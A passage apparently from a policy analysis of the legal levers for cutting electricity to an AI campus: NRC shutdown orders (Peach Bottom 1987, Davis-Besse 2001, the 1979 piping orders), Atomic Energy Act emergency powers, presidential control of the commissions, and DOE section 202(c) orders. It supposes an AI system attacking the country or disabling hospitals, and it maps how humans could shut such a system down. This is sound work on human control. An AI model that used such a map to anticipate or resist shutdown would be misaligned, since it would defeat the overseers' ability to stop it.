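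Google's purchase averages about 81 MW per reactor, so an order to stop one reactor would remove only a small part of what Google has bought. Stopping all 11 would take several gigawatts from the region, most of which the reactors were already supplying to other customers. An uprate that increases a reactor's licensed power also needs NRC approval, but if the NRC refused, the reactor would keep running at its present level.

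Direct connection is rare compared with these deals. Crane, Calvert Cliffs, the 11 reactors in the Google deal and Talen's new contract at Susquehanna add up to about 3,800 MW of nuclear supply that buyers have contracted to receive through the grid. Susquehanna has 300 MW behind the meter, which Talen is phasing out. The comparison somewhat overstates the grid's lead, since Crane is still closed and much of the other supply will arrive over several years. But the preference for the grid is clear, and the flexibility that Amazon gained by moving to it at Susquehanna helps explain why.

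Constellation's newest offer depends even less on any one reactor. Martucci (2026) reports in *Constellation pursues hybrid capacity contracts alongside nuclear uprates* that in November 2026 the company described contracts combining its existing reactors with batteries, other generation and demand response, in which customers agree to use less electricity when the grid is short. If a reactor under such a contract stopped, the other sources could make up part of the loss. The demand response might give someone a contractual right to ask customers to use less electricity, but those customers would not necessarily be the data centers.

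## How the NRC shuts a reactor: Peach Bottom in 1987 and Davis-Besse in 2001

Once a reactor has permission to run, the NRC can stop it against its owner's wishes only by issuing an order. In 1987 it ordered Peach Bottom, in Pennsylvania, to shut down a week after hearing that operators were sleeping in the control room, and the reactor was cold the next day. In 2001 NRC staff drafted a shutdown order for Davis-Besse, in Ohio, but let the plant run almost seven weeks past the date they had wanted it to stop, while acid ate through the reactor's lid.

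### The power to issue an order

The NRC's authority comes from the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. Section 161 authorizes orders that protect health or minimize danger to life or property, and section 186 lets the agency revoke a license. The grounds for revocation include a false statement in the application, a breach of the license's terms, and facts that would have justified refusing the license. The Act allows the NRC to close a plant when there is no reasonable assurance that it operates safely, according to *Nuclear Regulation* (1987), a report by Congress's audit agency, GAO (now called the Government Accountability Office).

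Section 2.202 of the NRC's rules in the Code of Federal Regulations, titled "Orders," sets out how the agency can modify, suspend or revoke a license by order. The order must allege violations, "potentially hazardous conditions" or other facts that justify the action, so the NRC can stop a plant even if its owner has broken no rule. The owner must answer under oath, normally within 20 days, and can demand a hearing. Anyone else the order may harm can also request a hearing if they meet the NRC's tests for outside parties. A technology company that had lost its power supply might request one, but the NRC's judges have generally not accepted purely economic loss as sufficient grounds.

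An order takes effect immediately, before any hearing, if the NRC finds that public health, safety or interest requires it, or that a violation was willful. The NRC must give its reasons. The owner can then ask the agency's presiding officer to set aside the immediate effect by arguing that the order rests on "mere suspicion, unfounded allegations, or error". The owner must support this with evidence, and NRC staff have five days to respond. The staff must persuade the officer that adequate evidence supports the order, which is easier than proving the whole case at a full hearing.

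These rules strongly favor keeping the reactor off while the owner contests the order. The presiding officer may not suspend the order while considering the owner's motion. If the officer rules for the owner, the ruling goes to the NRC's commissioners and has no effect until they act on it. If the officer rules for the staff, that decision is final within the agency, and the owner can then go to federal court. The NRC revised parts of this procedure in 2015. As background to the change, the Federal Register (2015) describes a dispute over an immediately effective order the NRC issued in 2006 to David Geisen, a former Davis-Besse employee.

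In practice, one senior NRC official can sign a shutdown order without a vote of the five commissioners, although the rule refers to orders issued by "the Commission." Harold Denton, who ran the office in charge of reactors, signed the orders that closed five reactors in 1979. Victor Stello, the head of the NRC's staff, issued the Peach Bottom order. The draft order for Davis-Besse had a signature line for Samuel Collins, who by then held Denton's old job. The commissioners can still intervene, and the staff sent them the Davis-Besse draft in advance.

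### Shutdowns that need no order

Most safety shutdowns happen without an NRC order. A plant's technical specifications state which equipment must be working while the reactor runs and how long operators have to repair it. If a required pump fails and they cannot fix it in the time allowed, the license requires them to shut down the reactor, and the NRC has to step in only if they do not.

An owner can also agree to shut a reactor down, or to keep it shut until a problem is fixed. One of the NRC's regional offices then writes a confirmatory action letter recording the owner's promises. To make them more binding, the agency can put them into a confirmatory order. NRC's *Escalated Enforcement Actions Issued to Reactor Licensees* lists one for Palisades in May 2016 that formalized commitments from a mediation and did not close the plant. An owner who consents to an order in writing gives up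 the right to a hearing and the right to challenge the order in court.

In July 1988 the NRC listed seven shut reactors that needed its authorization to restart: two at Peach Bottom, three at Browns Ferry, and one each at Pilgrim and Sequoyah. Only the Peach Bottom reactors were under a shutdown order. The owners of the others had shut them down themselves. GAO had seen the same pattern in 1987 at five plants with long records of violations, none of which the NRC had closed. Four shut down either because an incident made it impossible to keep running or because the utility closed the plant once its problems had become severe.

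### Peach Bottom: a week from tip to order

Peach Bottom is on the Susquehanna River, about 19 miles south of Lancaster, Pennsylvania. In 1987 the Philadelphia Electric Company operated two reactors there, Units 2 and 3, of roughly 1,100 MW each. The NRC had been unhappy with the plant's operators for years, and had fined the company three times in 1983 and 1984 for violations caused by staff mistakes. One night in June 1985 an NRC inspector saw the Unit 3 operator sitting at the control panel with his head back and his eyes closed. The operator denied being asleep and said he had been trying to make the inspector think he was. A year later the NRC fined the company again, this time $200,000, and wrote to its chairman about the staff's complacency.

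On March 24, 1987, the NRC's regional office received information that operators at Peach Bottom had been sleeping on duty, and within a week it had confirmed enough to act. According to the NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987), one or more of the control room staff, including supervisors, had at times slept or otherwise neglected their duties over at least five months, particularly on the 11 p.m. to 7 a.m. shift. Plant managers either knew and tolerated this or should have known. The NRC's *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company* adds that operators had played video games and at times left the control room area unattended.

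The NRC issued its order on March 31. The agency said it no longer had reasonable assurance that the company would run the plant safely, and it described continued operation as an immediate threat to public health and safety, although no equipment had failed and nobody had been hurt. That August, the Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission noted that the order was formally an "Order Suspending Power Operation and Order to Show Cause" and took effect upon issuance. An order to show cause requires the owner to explain why the NRC should not do what it proposes, but in this case the NRC suspended operation before hearing the explanation.

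The company had 36 hours to shut down Unit 3. Unit 2 had been out for refueling since March 13, so the order stopped only one running reactor. According to *Peach Bottom Atomic Power Station Status Report* (Linville, 1987), Unit 3 reached cold shutdown on April 1, meaning its cooling water was below the boiling point. A reactor stops generating electricity well before that. The 36 hours gave the crew time to reduce power and cool the reactor in an orderly way, but the NRC's rules do not require it to allow that time. If the danger were greater, the NRC could order the operators to trip the reactor at once, which takes seconds.

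The NRC took much longer to find out about the sleeping at Peach Bottom than to stop the reactor. It keeps its own inspectors at every operating plant, yet the sleeping had gone on for months before somebody told the regional office. Gutierrez (1987) recorded in a memo, *Allegation of NRC Inspector Sleeping in Peach Bottom Control Room*, that the company's lawyer had passed on a third-hand story that an operator twice had to wake an NRC inspector who had fallen asleep in the control room. That is weak evidence about the inspector, but an official who relied on the NRC to stop a reactor for safety reasons would also be relying on its inspectors to notice the problem.

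### What Peach Bottom had to do to restart

The order required the company to submit a detailed plan, and to get the NRC's approval of it, before it proposed running either unit again. The company's first attempt, in August 1987, named four causes:

- poor leadership by the plant's managers
- a failure to train replacement operators in time
- a culture carried over from fossil-fuel plants and from nuclear practice before the Three Mile Island accident
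- slowness at headquarters to see how serious the problems had become

In October, the NRC's staff put off further review of this plan. The NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988) explains that the company had not dealt with its own failure to find and correct the problem or shown how its remedies would address the causes.

The company reorganized its nuclear staff and submitted a new plan in stages between November 1987 and April 1988. It replaced the whole chain of operations managers at the plant and put a licensed engineer in charge of each shift. The NRC held public meetings and asked Pennsylvania and neighboring Maryland for comments. It also proposed to fine the company $1.25 million and 33 current or former operators $500 to $1,000 each, its first fines against individual operators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear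 Operators Slept on Job; Fine of $1.25 Million Proposed*.

In April 1989 the commissioners voted 3–0 to lift the order, according to the Los Angeles Times article *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*. The plant still had to complete a checklist of technical items before it reached full power. In a 1988 briefing for Maryland's members of Congress, the NRC had said it would watch a restart around the clock and set "hold points" that the company could not pass without permission.

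The Peach Bottom reactors had been off for two years over a problem that involved no damaged equipment. The order kept them shut until the NRC approved a restart, and Crane needs the same approval today. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (1989) judged the agency's handling of the restart reasonable but recommended written criteria for future cases. The NRC adopted such criteria in March 1990.

### Davis-Besse: the order the staff drafted

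Davis-Besse, which FirstEnergy operated in 2001, is an 882 MW reactor on Lake Erie, about 20 miles east of Toledo. It is a pressurized-water reactor, which keeps its cooling water under high pressure to prevent boiling. A steel lid called the vessel head, 18 feet across and six inches thick, closes the top of the reactor vessel. Sixty-nine metal tubes, called nozzles, ran through the head in 2001 and held the mechanisms that move the control rods.

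That spring, inspections at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found large cracks running around the circumference of several nozzles. Engineers had known for years about lengthwise cracks, which they thought were less dangerous. A crack around the circumference could break the nozzle off. High pressure would then eject it and leave a hole through which the reactor would lose cooling water.

On August 3, 2001, the NRC sent a bulletin to the owners of pressurized-water reactors, asking those whose plants were most at risk to inspect their nozzles by December 31 or explain why they could safely wait. A bulletin requires an answer but cannot compel an inspection. Nearly all owners of high-risk reactors agreed to the date. FirstEnergy wanted to wait until the end of March 2002, when it already planned to shut Davis-Besse for refueling, according to GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004).

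On November 3, Hiser sent NRC colleagues a draft order that would have required a shutdown by December 31 (Hiser, 2001, *Davis-Besse Order*). The draft was "effective immediately", so it would bind FirstEnergy on receipt, although the reactor could run until the deadline.

The evidence in the draft was indirect but strong. FirstEnergy had checked the nozzles with a remote camera during refueling outages, but it saw only 65 of the 69 in 1996, 50 in 1998 and 45 in 2000. Deposits of boric acid, a chemical in the cooling water, hid the rest, and the company blamed the deposits on leaks from other parts. Babcock & Wilcox had designed Davis-Besse and six other plants. Recent inspections had found leaks and cracks in the nozzles at all six, including the more dangerous circumferential cracks at three.

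Davis-Besse had done the inspections that the rules required, which was legally awkward for the staff, so they argued that the rules themselves were inadequate. A leaking nozzle at Oconee had lost less than a gallon of water a year, too little for a plant's instruments to detect, and the required visual check could miss a crack until it was far advanced. In the draft, the staff tested Davis-Besse against five principles that the NRC uses to weigh risk. The plant met only one, compliance with current regulations. It failed the other four, which call for several independent barriers against a release, a sufficient safety margin, no more than a small increase in risk, and measurements to check the risk estimate.

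In the draft, the staff put the chance of core damage after a nozzle failure at about 5.3 in 1,000. NRC guidance allowed a plant with a low starting risk to add no more than 1 in 100,000 a year to that risk. Dividing the second figure by the first gives 0.0019, so to stay within the limit, nozzle failures would have to occur less than about once in 530 years of operation. The staff doubted that anyone could justify such a low failure rate for an aging plant whose nozzles nobody had fully inspected.

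### The February compromise and the hole in the vessel head

On November 21 the staff sent the commissioners a draft order that the agency's senior managers and lawyers had agreed to. Eight days later Collins, the official who was to sign it, decided to let FirstEnergy run the reactor until February 16, 2002, if it took extra precautions, such as keeping an additional operator in the control room.

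That was 47 days after the date in the draft order and 43 days before the date FirstEnergy had asked for. A date so close to the midpoint looks like the result of bargaining, although the NRC also said a risk estimate supported the delay.

FirstEnergy shut the reactor down in mid-February and found three cracked nozzles, about what the staff had expected. Workers also removed about 900 pounds of boric acid from the vessel head. On March 7 they discovered that acid from the leaking nozzles had eaten a cavity the size of a pineapple into the steel. Only the stainless steel lining remained at the bottom. It was less than a third of an inch thick and not designed to hold pressure, and it had begun to bulge and crack. If it had given way, the reactor would have lost its cooling water. If the backup systems had then failed, the core would probably have melted.

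An NRC inspection team concluded that the corrosion had been going on for at least four years. In May 2004 the agency estimated, with considerable uncertainty, that the head could have lasted another 2 to 13 months after the shutdown. FirstEnergy's preferred shutdown date would have used about six weeks of that time. The company replaced the head and the plant's management, spent about $640 million on the shutdown and restart preparations, and received permission to run the reactor again in March 2004.

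GAO found that NRC inspectors had seen warning signs, including boric acid on the reactor vessel head and air monitors clogged with it, but had not understood or fully reported them. The NRC had rated FirstEnergy a good performer, which led to fewer inspections. As at Peach Bottom, the NRC failed to detect the problem, and the evidence it missed would have made the staff's case for an order much stronger.

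### The inspector general and the owner's costs

The NRC's inspector general, Hubert Bell, found in a report dated December 30, 2002, that the delay was "driven in large part by a desire to lessen the financial impact" on FirstEnergy of an early shutdown. Bell accepted that the decision to allow the delay served one of the NRC's performance goals, reducing unnecessary regulatory burden. He concluded that it also defeated the purpose of the August bulletin, which was to get risky plants inspected promptly.

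The commissioners rejected most of the report. The NRC's chairman replied on their behalf nine days later in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse Regarding Damage to the Reactor Vessel* (Meserve, 2003). He wrote that the NRC considers an owner's costs only after it is satisfied about safety, and that its expert staff had unanimously agreed the plant could run until February 16 without a significant safety concern. The cracks turned out to be the size and type the staff had predicted. Nobody at the NRC had known about the cavity, so he thought it unfair to judge the decision by it.

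Meserve was right about hindsight, but his defense depends on the quality of the safety judgment, which GAO found in 2004 to be poor. The NRC had no guidance for deciding whether to shut a plant, so the staff used guidance on license changes and did not always follow it. They took more than a year to set out their reasons. GAO's consultants, three professors of nuclear engineering, found serious problems with the risk estimate. It understated the danger, yet even the estimated risk exceeded the level that the NRC generally accepts. If the safety case was that weak, the staff had much less room to consider FirstEnergy's costs than Meserve implied. Bell's claim about the staff's motives is harder to prove.

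Bell also found that the NRC seemed to want "absolute proof" of a safety problem before it would close a plant. Meserve denied this but acknowledged a difficulty with one possible basis for an order. The plant's technical specifications did not permit leaks from the nozzles, but the staff could not base an order on a violation without establishing that there was a leak, and they could inspect the nozzles thoroughly only with the reactor shut down. The draft order avoided this problem by relying on a potentially hazardous condition instead.

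Bell and Meserve disagreed about whether the threat was real. According to Bell, Collins said he had never intended to issue the order because he lacked a regulatory basis for it. Meserve answered that no senior staff member remembered Collins raising such doubts, and that the NRC would have issued the order if FirstEnergy had not justified a later date. The draft order seems to have had some effect, since FirstEnergy gave up six weeks of operation, though it might not have done so if it had known of Collins's doubts.

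### Five reactors in one day

The NRC had acted more boldly in March 1979, when it ordered five reactors to shut down because of an error in a computer program. The engineering firm Stone & Webster had used the program to check that pipes in the plants' safety systems would survive an earthquake. An earthquake shakes a building sideways and up and down, and each motion can push a pipe in either direction. The program added these loads with their plus and minus signs, so loads in opposite directions canceled each other. This is valid only if the engineer knows exactly when each load occurs. For loads of +4 and −3, the program's method gives 1, adding their sizes gives 7, and taking the square root of the sum of their squares, as newer programs did, gives 5.

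The NRC learned of the error on March 8, at a meeting about the Beaver Valley plant in Pennsylvania. The next day it learned that the error also affected FitzPatrick in New York, Maine Yankee, and both units at Surry in Virginia. Its staff spent the weekend at Stone & Webster's offices in Boston reviewing the recalculations. By March 12, incomplete results showed excessive stress in several important systems, as the agency later told a member of Congress (NRC, 1979). A single earthquake could have broken a cooling pipe and disabled the equipment meant to deal with the break.

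Denton signed the orders on March 13, five days after the meeting. They took effect at once and gave the owners 48 hours to reach cold shutdown, according to *Information Notice No. 79-06, Stress Analysis of Safety-Related Piping* (Moseley, 1979). Two of the five reactors were already off. Beaver Valley's owner had shut it down voluntarily on March 9, and Surry 2 was having its steam generators replaced. The orders therefore stopped at most three running reactors and kept the other two from starting.

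The NRC lifted the order for Maine Yankee on May 24, after ten weeks, when engineers had finished recalculating and modifying its pipes. The agency was still working on the other four plants in June. It had given each plant its own review team so that one difficult case would not delay the rest.

The NRC negotiated for weeks in 2001 over cracks that Davis-Besse probably already had, although in 1979 it had acted within days on unfinished calculations about a possible earthquake. One important difference is that an earthquake could have damaged several safety systems together, while a broken nozzle would have left the backup cooling intact. Still, the 1979 orders show how quickly the agency can move when its staff are convinced.

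They also show that a single discovery can close plants in several states. Google's purchase from 11 Constellation reactors is therefore more exposed to a fault in a design, component or calculation that many of the reactors share than to trouble at any one reactor.

### How often the NRC has used the power

GAO has published two conflicting counts of shutdown orders for operating plants. In 1987 it wrote that five operating plants had been ordered shut over the previous 25 years, a period that began under the NRC's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission. In 2004 it counted only one enforcement order to close an operating plant in the NRC's 28-year history, the one at Peach Bottom. The later count leaves out the 1979 orders, perhaps because they dealt with a design error rather than an owner's misconduct. Peach Bottom and the 1979 orders together covered seven reactors, at most four of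 which were running.

Advocates of stricter regulation see the small number of shutdown orders as a sign of reluctance. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *You Might be Operating an Unsafe Reactor If…* says that the NRC had not identified a reactor unsafe enough to close in the nearly three decades after Peach Bottom. Between January 1981 and April 1987, the agency issued roughly 500 to 600 orders to power plants, but almost all required design improvements. Its inspectors recorded 12,170 safety violations in fiscal years 1981 to 1986.

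A low count could also mean that the threat of an order works, because owners who expect one have good reason to shut down first and keep some control over the timing. Beaver Valley's owner did so in 1979. Davis-Besse fits both explanations, since FirstEnergy agreed to shut down early but won a later date than the staff had wanted.

The stronger complaint is that nobody can predict when the NRC will act. In 1987 GAO reported that the commissioners could not agree on what kind or degree of safety problem should close a plant, and that the agency had treated plants with similar problems differently. GAO recommended written guidelines for shutdowns. The NRC's research director answered that such decisions have to be made case by case. GAO repeated the recommendation after Davis-Besse. By then the NRC had had written criteria for restarting plants for 14 years, but it again disagreed that it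 needed new guidelines for shutting them down, saying its existing guidance was sufficient.

When security guards at Peach Bottom slept on duty two decades after the operators had, the NRC issued a finding of low to moderate significance in February 2008 but imposed no fine or shutdown. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Naughty and Nice Nuclear Nappers* contrasts the two responses but acknowledges that the cases differ in an important way, because managers in 1987 had known about the sleeping and tolerated it.

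### The rule changes of 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directed the NRC to finish rewriting its regulations by November 2026. As of July 9, 2026, the rule on orders in the Code of Federal Regulations had changed little. An amendment of March 30, 2026, added references to Part 53, a new licensing route for advanced reactors, so the NRC can order a reactor licensed that way to stop as it can an older one. The rule still allowed immediately effective orders on the same grounds and still barred the presiding officer from suspending them.

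Rules issued since July may have changed some details of the procedure, but they could not have removed the NRC's power to shut a reactor, because that power comes from the Atomic Energy Act, which only Congress can amend. The executive order may have more effect on how willing the NRC is to use it. The order told the agency to consider the economic and national security benefits of nuclear energy as well as safety, which gives an official deciding whether to close a plant a formal reason to count the lost electricity against closing it. Even without such an order, the staff at Davis-Besse were inclined to give the owner more time.

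## Stopping a reactor for reasons other than safety, and ordering plants to keep running

The NRC's shutdown orders at Peach Bottom and in 1979 dealt with dangers at the plants. An official worried about an AI campus might want to stop a sound reactor whose owner has broken no rule, and would need a reason unrelated to the reactor's condition. The Atomic Energy Act gives the NRC two general grounds for regulating reactors: the health and safety of the public, and the "common defense and security". Both phrases appear in the Act's licensing provisions, as codified in the Department of Energy's *Atomic Energy Act 1954*.

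### What the two phrases cover

Courts connect the NRC's safety role to nuclear hazards, even though an AI system that disabled hospitals would also literally threaten public health. In a 1983 case brought by Pacific Gas & Electric, a California utility, the Supreme Court said the federal government controls the safety and "nuclear" aspects of generating power, while the states decide whether they need a plant and what its electricity should cost. A customer's use of the electricity falls into neither category. Nobody has litigated whether the NRC could close a sound reactor on safety grounds because of its customer, but it almost certainly could not.

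The leading case on "common defense and security," *Siegel v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1968), points to a narrower meaning than the phrase has in ordinary English, which would seem to include an AI system attacking the country. Siegel opposed two reactors at Turkey Point in Florida and wanted the commission, the NRC's predecessor, to require a design that could survive an enemy attack. The commission refused because it understood the phrase to cover the safeguarding of nuclear material, foreign control of plants, secret data, and the supply of material for defense. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the refusal and concluded that Congress had mainly wanted to keep nuclear material and classified information out of the wrong hands.

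The NRC has since used the phrase more freely. In February 2002, after the September 11 attacks, it cited both grounds when it ordered every operating nuclear plant to strengthen its security immediately. It was still concerned that attackers might damage a reactor or steal its fuel.

The best argument for a wider reading starts from section 161 of the Act, which lets the NRC issue orders on the use of nuclear material to promote the common defense and security. A reactor uses nuclear material to make electricity, so if that electricity runs an AI system that is attacking the country, stopping the reactor ends a harmful use of the material. The *Siegel* court also called the Act "virtually unique" in how much it left to the agency's judgment.

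This argument would let the NRC judge every customer of every reactor, and Congress gave the agency neither standards nor staff for that. Courts also stopped deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes after the Supreme Court decided *Loper Bright* in 2024. A court would probably reject the order, especially if the campus were in front of the meter, because stopping the reactor would not stop the computers. The case would be closer if the campus were behind the meter. These predictions are inferences, since no court has faced the question.

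NRC officials might be tempted to give a minor safety fault as the official reason for a shutdown. In 2019 the Supreme Court rejected the Commerce Department's contrived explanation for adding a citizenship question to the census, and a plant's owner would cite that decision. Still, under the NRC's procedures, an immediately effective order stays in force while the owner contests it within the agency. Even an unlawful order could therefore keep a reactor off for days or weeks unless a federal court quickly blocked it.

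### Section 108: an emergency that Congress declares

The Act also gives the NRC express emergency powers. Under section 108, codified as *Suspension of licenses during war or national emergency*, the NRC may suspend any license it has granted if it judges this necessary to the common defense and security. It may also take back special nuclear material (plutonium and enriched uranium, including reactor fuel), order a licensed plant to operate, and send people in to run the plant or recover the material.

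The NRC has these powers only after Congress declares a state of war or national emergency. The agency's regulation on nuclear material, in the eCFR's *Suspension and operation in war or national emergency*, contains the same condition. The text is clear enough to settle that a declaration by the President does not meet it. President Trump declared a national energy emergency in January 2025 through Executive Order 14156, which DOE cites in its emergency orders, but that declaration gave the NRC no powers under section 108. Congress last declared war in 1942, twelve years before it passed the Act.

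If Congress declared an emergency over an AI system, the NRC would have a strong case for using section 108. The emergency would not have to involve nuclear power, and Congress left the decision to the agency's "judgment", which courts are reluctant to overrule on matters of defense. A judge would probably uphold a suspension that the NRC could connect to the emergency, at least for a reactor that supplied power directly to the system's computers.

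The practical case for a suspension is weak, because a Congress that could agree on a declaration could also pass a law ordering the campus to shut down, and that law could cover grid power and backup generators as well as the reactor. A suspension would also leave a dispute about compensation. The full wording, in Counsel Stack's *Suspension of licenses during war or national emergency*, requires the government to pay just compensation for damage caused by taking the material or operating the plant, but this requirement does not mention an owner's losses when the NRC only suspends the license.

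### Section 186: taking the fuel or running the plant

Section 186, which covers revoking licenses, gives the NRC a faster power that needs no declaration from Congress. Revocation normally requires written notice and a chance for the owner to correct the problem, with exceptions for willful violations and urgent cases. Once the NRC has revoked a license, it may immediately take possession of the owner's nuclear material, according to the U.S. Code. If it finds a case to be of "extreme importance to the national defense and security", or to public health and safety, it may take the material, or enter the plant and operate it, before following any of the usual procedures. The government must pay just compensation for using the plant, according to FindLaw's *Revocation of licenses*.

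Removing a reactor's fuel would be a poor way to stop the computers it powers, because the electricity would stop as soon as workers shut the reactor down. They would then have to cool it, open the vessel and move highly radioactive assemblies under water, which would take days at best.

The NRC's power to enter and operate a plant would let it decide how much electricity the plant makes, including none. At a campus wired as Susquehanna's was, the NRC could arguably use this power to tell the plant's staff to open the isolation breaker while the reactor kept running. This is the only NRC power that might extend to the cable between a plant and its campus.

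The arguments against this use are serious. Congress wrote "operate", which most naturally means keeping a needed plant working. A breaker that serves a data center may not be part of the NRC-licensed nuclear facility. The agency would also depend on the company's crew, because reactor operators hold individual licenses for particular plants and the NRC has no spare crews. A court might also read "national defense and security" as narrowly as the *Siegel* court read "common defense and security".

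Judges can move quickly when the government takes over private property. President Truman seized the country's steel mills on April 8, 1952, and the Supreme Court ruled against him on June 2. Truman had no statute to rely on. The NRC would be in a better position because it would have section 186, but it would still have to persuade the court that Congress meant the section to cover a danger that came from the plant's customer. That intent would have to be inferred, though the section clearly allows the NRC to act before a hearing in a case of extreme importance.

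### How far the President can direct the NRC and FERC

Each commission has five members, and the commissions' founding laws let the President remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Those limits once gave commissioners some protection if they refused a president's request to stop a reactor or rewrite the terms of a data center's connection.

President Trump began to override that independence in 2025. In February, Executive Order 14215 required independent agencies to send significant regulations to the White House for review and barred federal employees from officially taking legal positions that contradict the President's or the Attorney General's. If the Attorney General decided that "common defense and security" covered a dangerous AI system, the NRC's lawyers would have to accept that interpretation, but a court would not have to. In June, Trump removed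 NRC commissioner Christopher Hanson without giving a cause.

A year later, the Supreme Court removed most of the remaining legal protection. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided 6–3 on June 29, 2026, it held that Congress could not restrict the President's power to fire members of the Federal Trade Commission. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the decision overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 case that had allowed such restrictions. Sidley's *The End of the Independent Agency* (2026) describes the holding as applying to the heads of agencies that exercise executive power. DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey's Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026) interprets it as covering most independent regulators. The Court treated the Federal Reserve differently in *Trump v. Cook*,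 decided the same day.

*Slaughter* did not involve the NRC or FERC, but it is safe to infer that the decision applies to both. They issue binding orders and impose penalties, which is executive work, and neither resembles a central bank. A president can now credibly threaten to fire commissioners who refuse an instruction. It is much less clear whether a president could personally sign an NRC or FERC order, because Congress gave the commissions the power to issue them.

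A president's control over the commissioners does not expand their legal powers. If "common defense and security" does not cover a reactor's customer, a request from the President does not change that, and FERC still needs evidence about rates or reliability before it can change a tariff. Each commission also needs three of its five members for a quorum, so a president who fired three would leave it unable to vote until the Senate confirmed replacements. A president in a hurry would therefore probably pressure the senior NRC official who can sign a shutdown order without a vote.

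### DOE's orders to keep old plants open

A president can direct the use of section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act more easily than any other power over electricity, because the Secretary of Energy exercises it and presidents have always been able to fire the Secretary at will. In 2025 and 2026, DOE used section 202(c) to keep power plants from closing.

J.H. Campbell, a 1,407 MW coal plant in Michigan, was due to close on May 31, 2025. Its owner, Consumers Energy, had spent years arranging replacements, and the state's regulators and the regional grid operator had approved the plan. On May 23, DOE ordered the company and the grid operator to take "all measures necessary" to keep the plant available, according to Earthjustice's *Request for Rehearing of Order No. 202-25-3* (2025). DOE also told the grid operator to use the plant in the way that cost customers the least.

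That order lasted 90 days, and DOE replaced it with another when it expired. Jones Day's *DOE Orders on Availability of Coal-Fired Power Plants Challenged in Court* (2026) lists similar orders for coal plants in Washington, Indiana and Colorado. Utility Dive reported that by the time DOE first defended the policy in court, the orders covered six plants totaling about 4,300 MW, and DOE had let none of them lapse. Eddystone, whose capacity rights Constellation has since transferred to Crane, was the only one of the six that did not burn coal. One of the Eddystone orders ran from May 25 to August 22, 2026, according to DOE's *Federal Power Act Section 202(c)* (2026).

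These orders concerned electricity supply and imposed no requirements on data centers. DOE justified them by citing the risk of blackouts and rising demand, some of it from data centers. Critics responded in The Regulatory Review's *The Energy Department Is Trying to Rewrite the Federal Power Act* (2026) that the North American Electric Reliability Corporation had lowered the region's risk for summer 2026 from "elevated" to "normal" without counting Campbell or the other plants under orders. Meanwhile, DOE had gone from claiming a summer emergency to claiming one that it expected to last for years. The critics' argument is stronger, because a shortage that DOE can foresee for years is a planning problem, and the states had a plan to address it.

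### What the D.C. Circuit decided in September 2026

Michigan, Illinois, Minnesota and a group of environmental organizations challenged the first Campbell order. The D.C. Circuit threw it out on September 11, 2026, in *People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy*.

Section 202(c) covers wars and also emergencies caused by sudden demand, shortages or "other causes". DOE argued that this list gave it wide discretion. The three judges disagreed and held that DOE must identify "a risk of substantial harm from inadequate electricity supply" that needs immediate action from DOE rather than the states.

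The judges based this reading partly on the order of the provisions. Section 202(a) helps utilities plan together voluntarily. Section 202(b) lets FERC order a connection or a sale of power, but only if a state or utility asks for it. Section 202(c) comes last and lets DOE act without being asked, so the judges took it to be a last resort. They also relied on federal officials' past use of the power for short crises, such as blackouts during wars or extreme weather. At Campbell, DOE had shown only that a shortfall was possible, without saying how severe it might be or when and where it might happen.

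The judges warned in their opinion that DOE's reading "invites frequent federal interventions" that would threaten the stability of the energy market (quoted in Howland, 2026, *Court rejects DOE 'emergency' order delaying coal plant retirement as overstep*).

On October 26 DOE asked the panel or the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the judges had wrongly required it to defer to the states. West Virginia and 12 other states filed a brief in support a week later (Climate Litigation Database, *People of the State of Michigan v. U.S. Department of Energy*). On November 13 DOE issued a seventh order for Campbell. The owner says it has spent more than $300 million to keep the plant open (Walton 2026, *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant*).

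The September decision is binding precedent in the D.C. Circuit unless the court changes it on rehearing. The section's meaning is not yet settled nationally, because companies and states can also bring these cases in other appeals courts, which might read it differently.

The ruling's timing may matter as much as its holding, because it came more than 15 months after the first order, which had expired in August 2025. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, noted before the ruling that the 90-day limit makes it hard to get a court to review an order while it is in force. Opponents had asked DOE to suspend the first order, but the plant kept running. If DOE issued a legally doubtful order against a data center, a company with good lawyers and a lot of money at stake could seek a stay within hours. If the courts denied the stay, the order might expire before any judge decided whether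 it was lawful.

DOE and the NRC could also give a plant's owner contradictory orders. If the NRC stopped a sound reactor because of its customer and the region then ran short of power, DOE could use section 202(c) to order the owner to run the reactor. The Federal Power Act protects an owner who breaks environmental rules to obey DOE, but that protection probably does not cover running a reactor without a valid license. No court has ruled on such a conflict. Since *Slaughter*, the President could probably end one by telling either agency to withdraw its order.

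### DOE's orders on data centers' generators

DOE has also issued a quite different kind of order, aimed at data centers. On January 22, 2026, as a severe winter storm approached, Secretary of Energy Chris Wright wrote to grid operators about how DOE might let them use customers' backup generators. Two days later, DOE gave the Texas grid operator that authority for three days, according to DOE's *Federal Power Act Section 202(c)* (2026). PJM and Duke Energy, a utility in the Carolinas, received similar orders on January 26.

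The Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-06* (2026) allowed PJM to direct backup generators at data centers and other large customers to run as a last resort, before or while cutting off firm customers. It exempted generators serving defense sites, hospitals, emergency call centers, water plants and similar facilities. The order was in effect for five days, and the department later extended it by two more. An AI campus that did military work might have claimed the defense exemption.

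PJM's *Notice Regarding Behind the Meter Emergency Procedure* (2026) describes how the order would have reached a data center. Grid operators declare three levels of energy emergency, and at the third they are cutting off firm customers or are about to. Before declaring the third level, PJM would tell the transmission owners how much relief it needed, and they would work with the local utilities, which would contact each data center through its usual account representative. PJM would move to the third level once the transmission owners reported that they had tried to reach the data centers, whether or not any had complied. The notice stressed that compliance was mandatory, but the procedure relied on the data centers to start their own generators.

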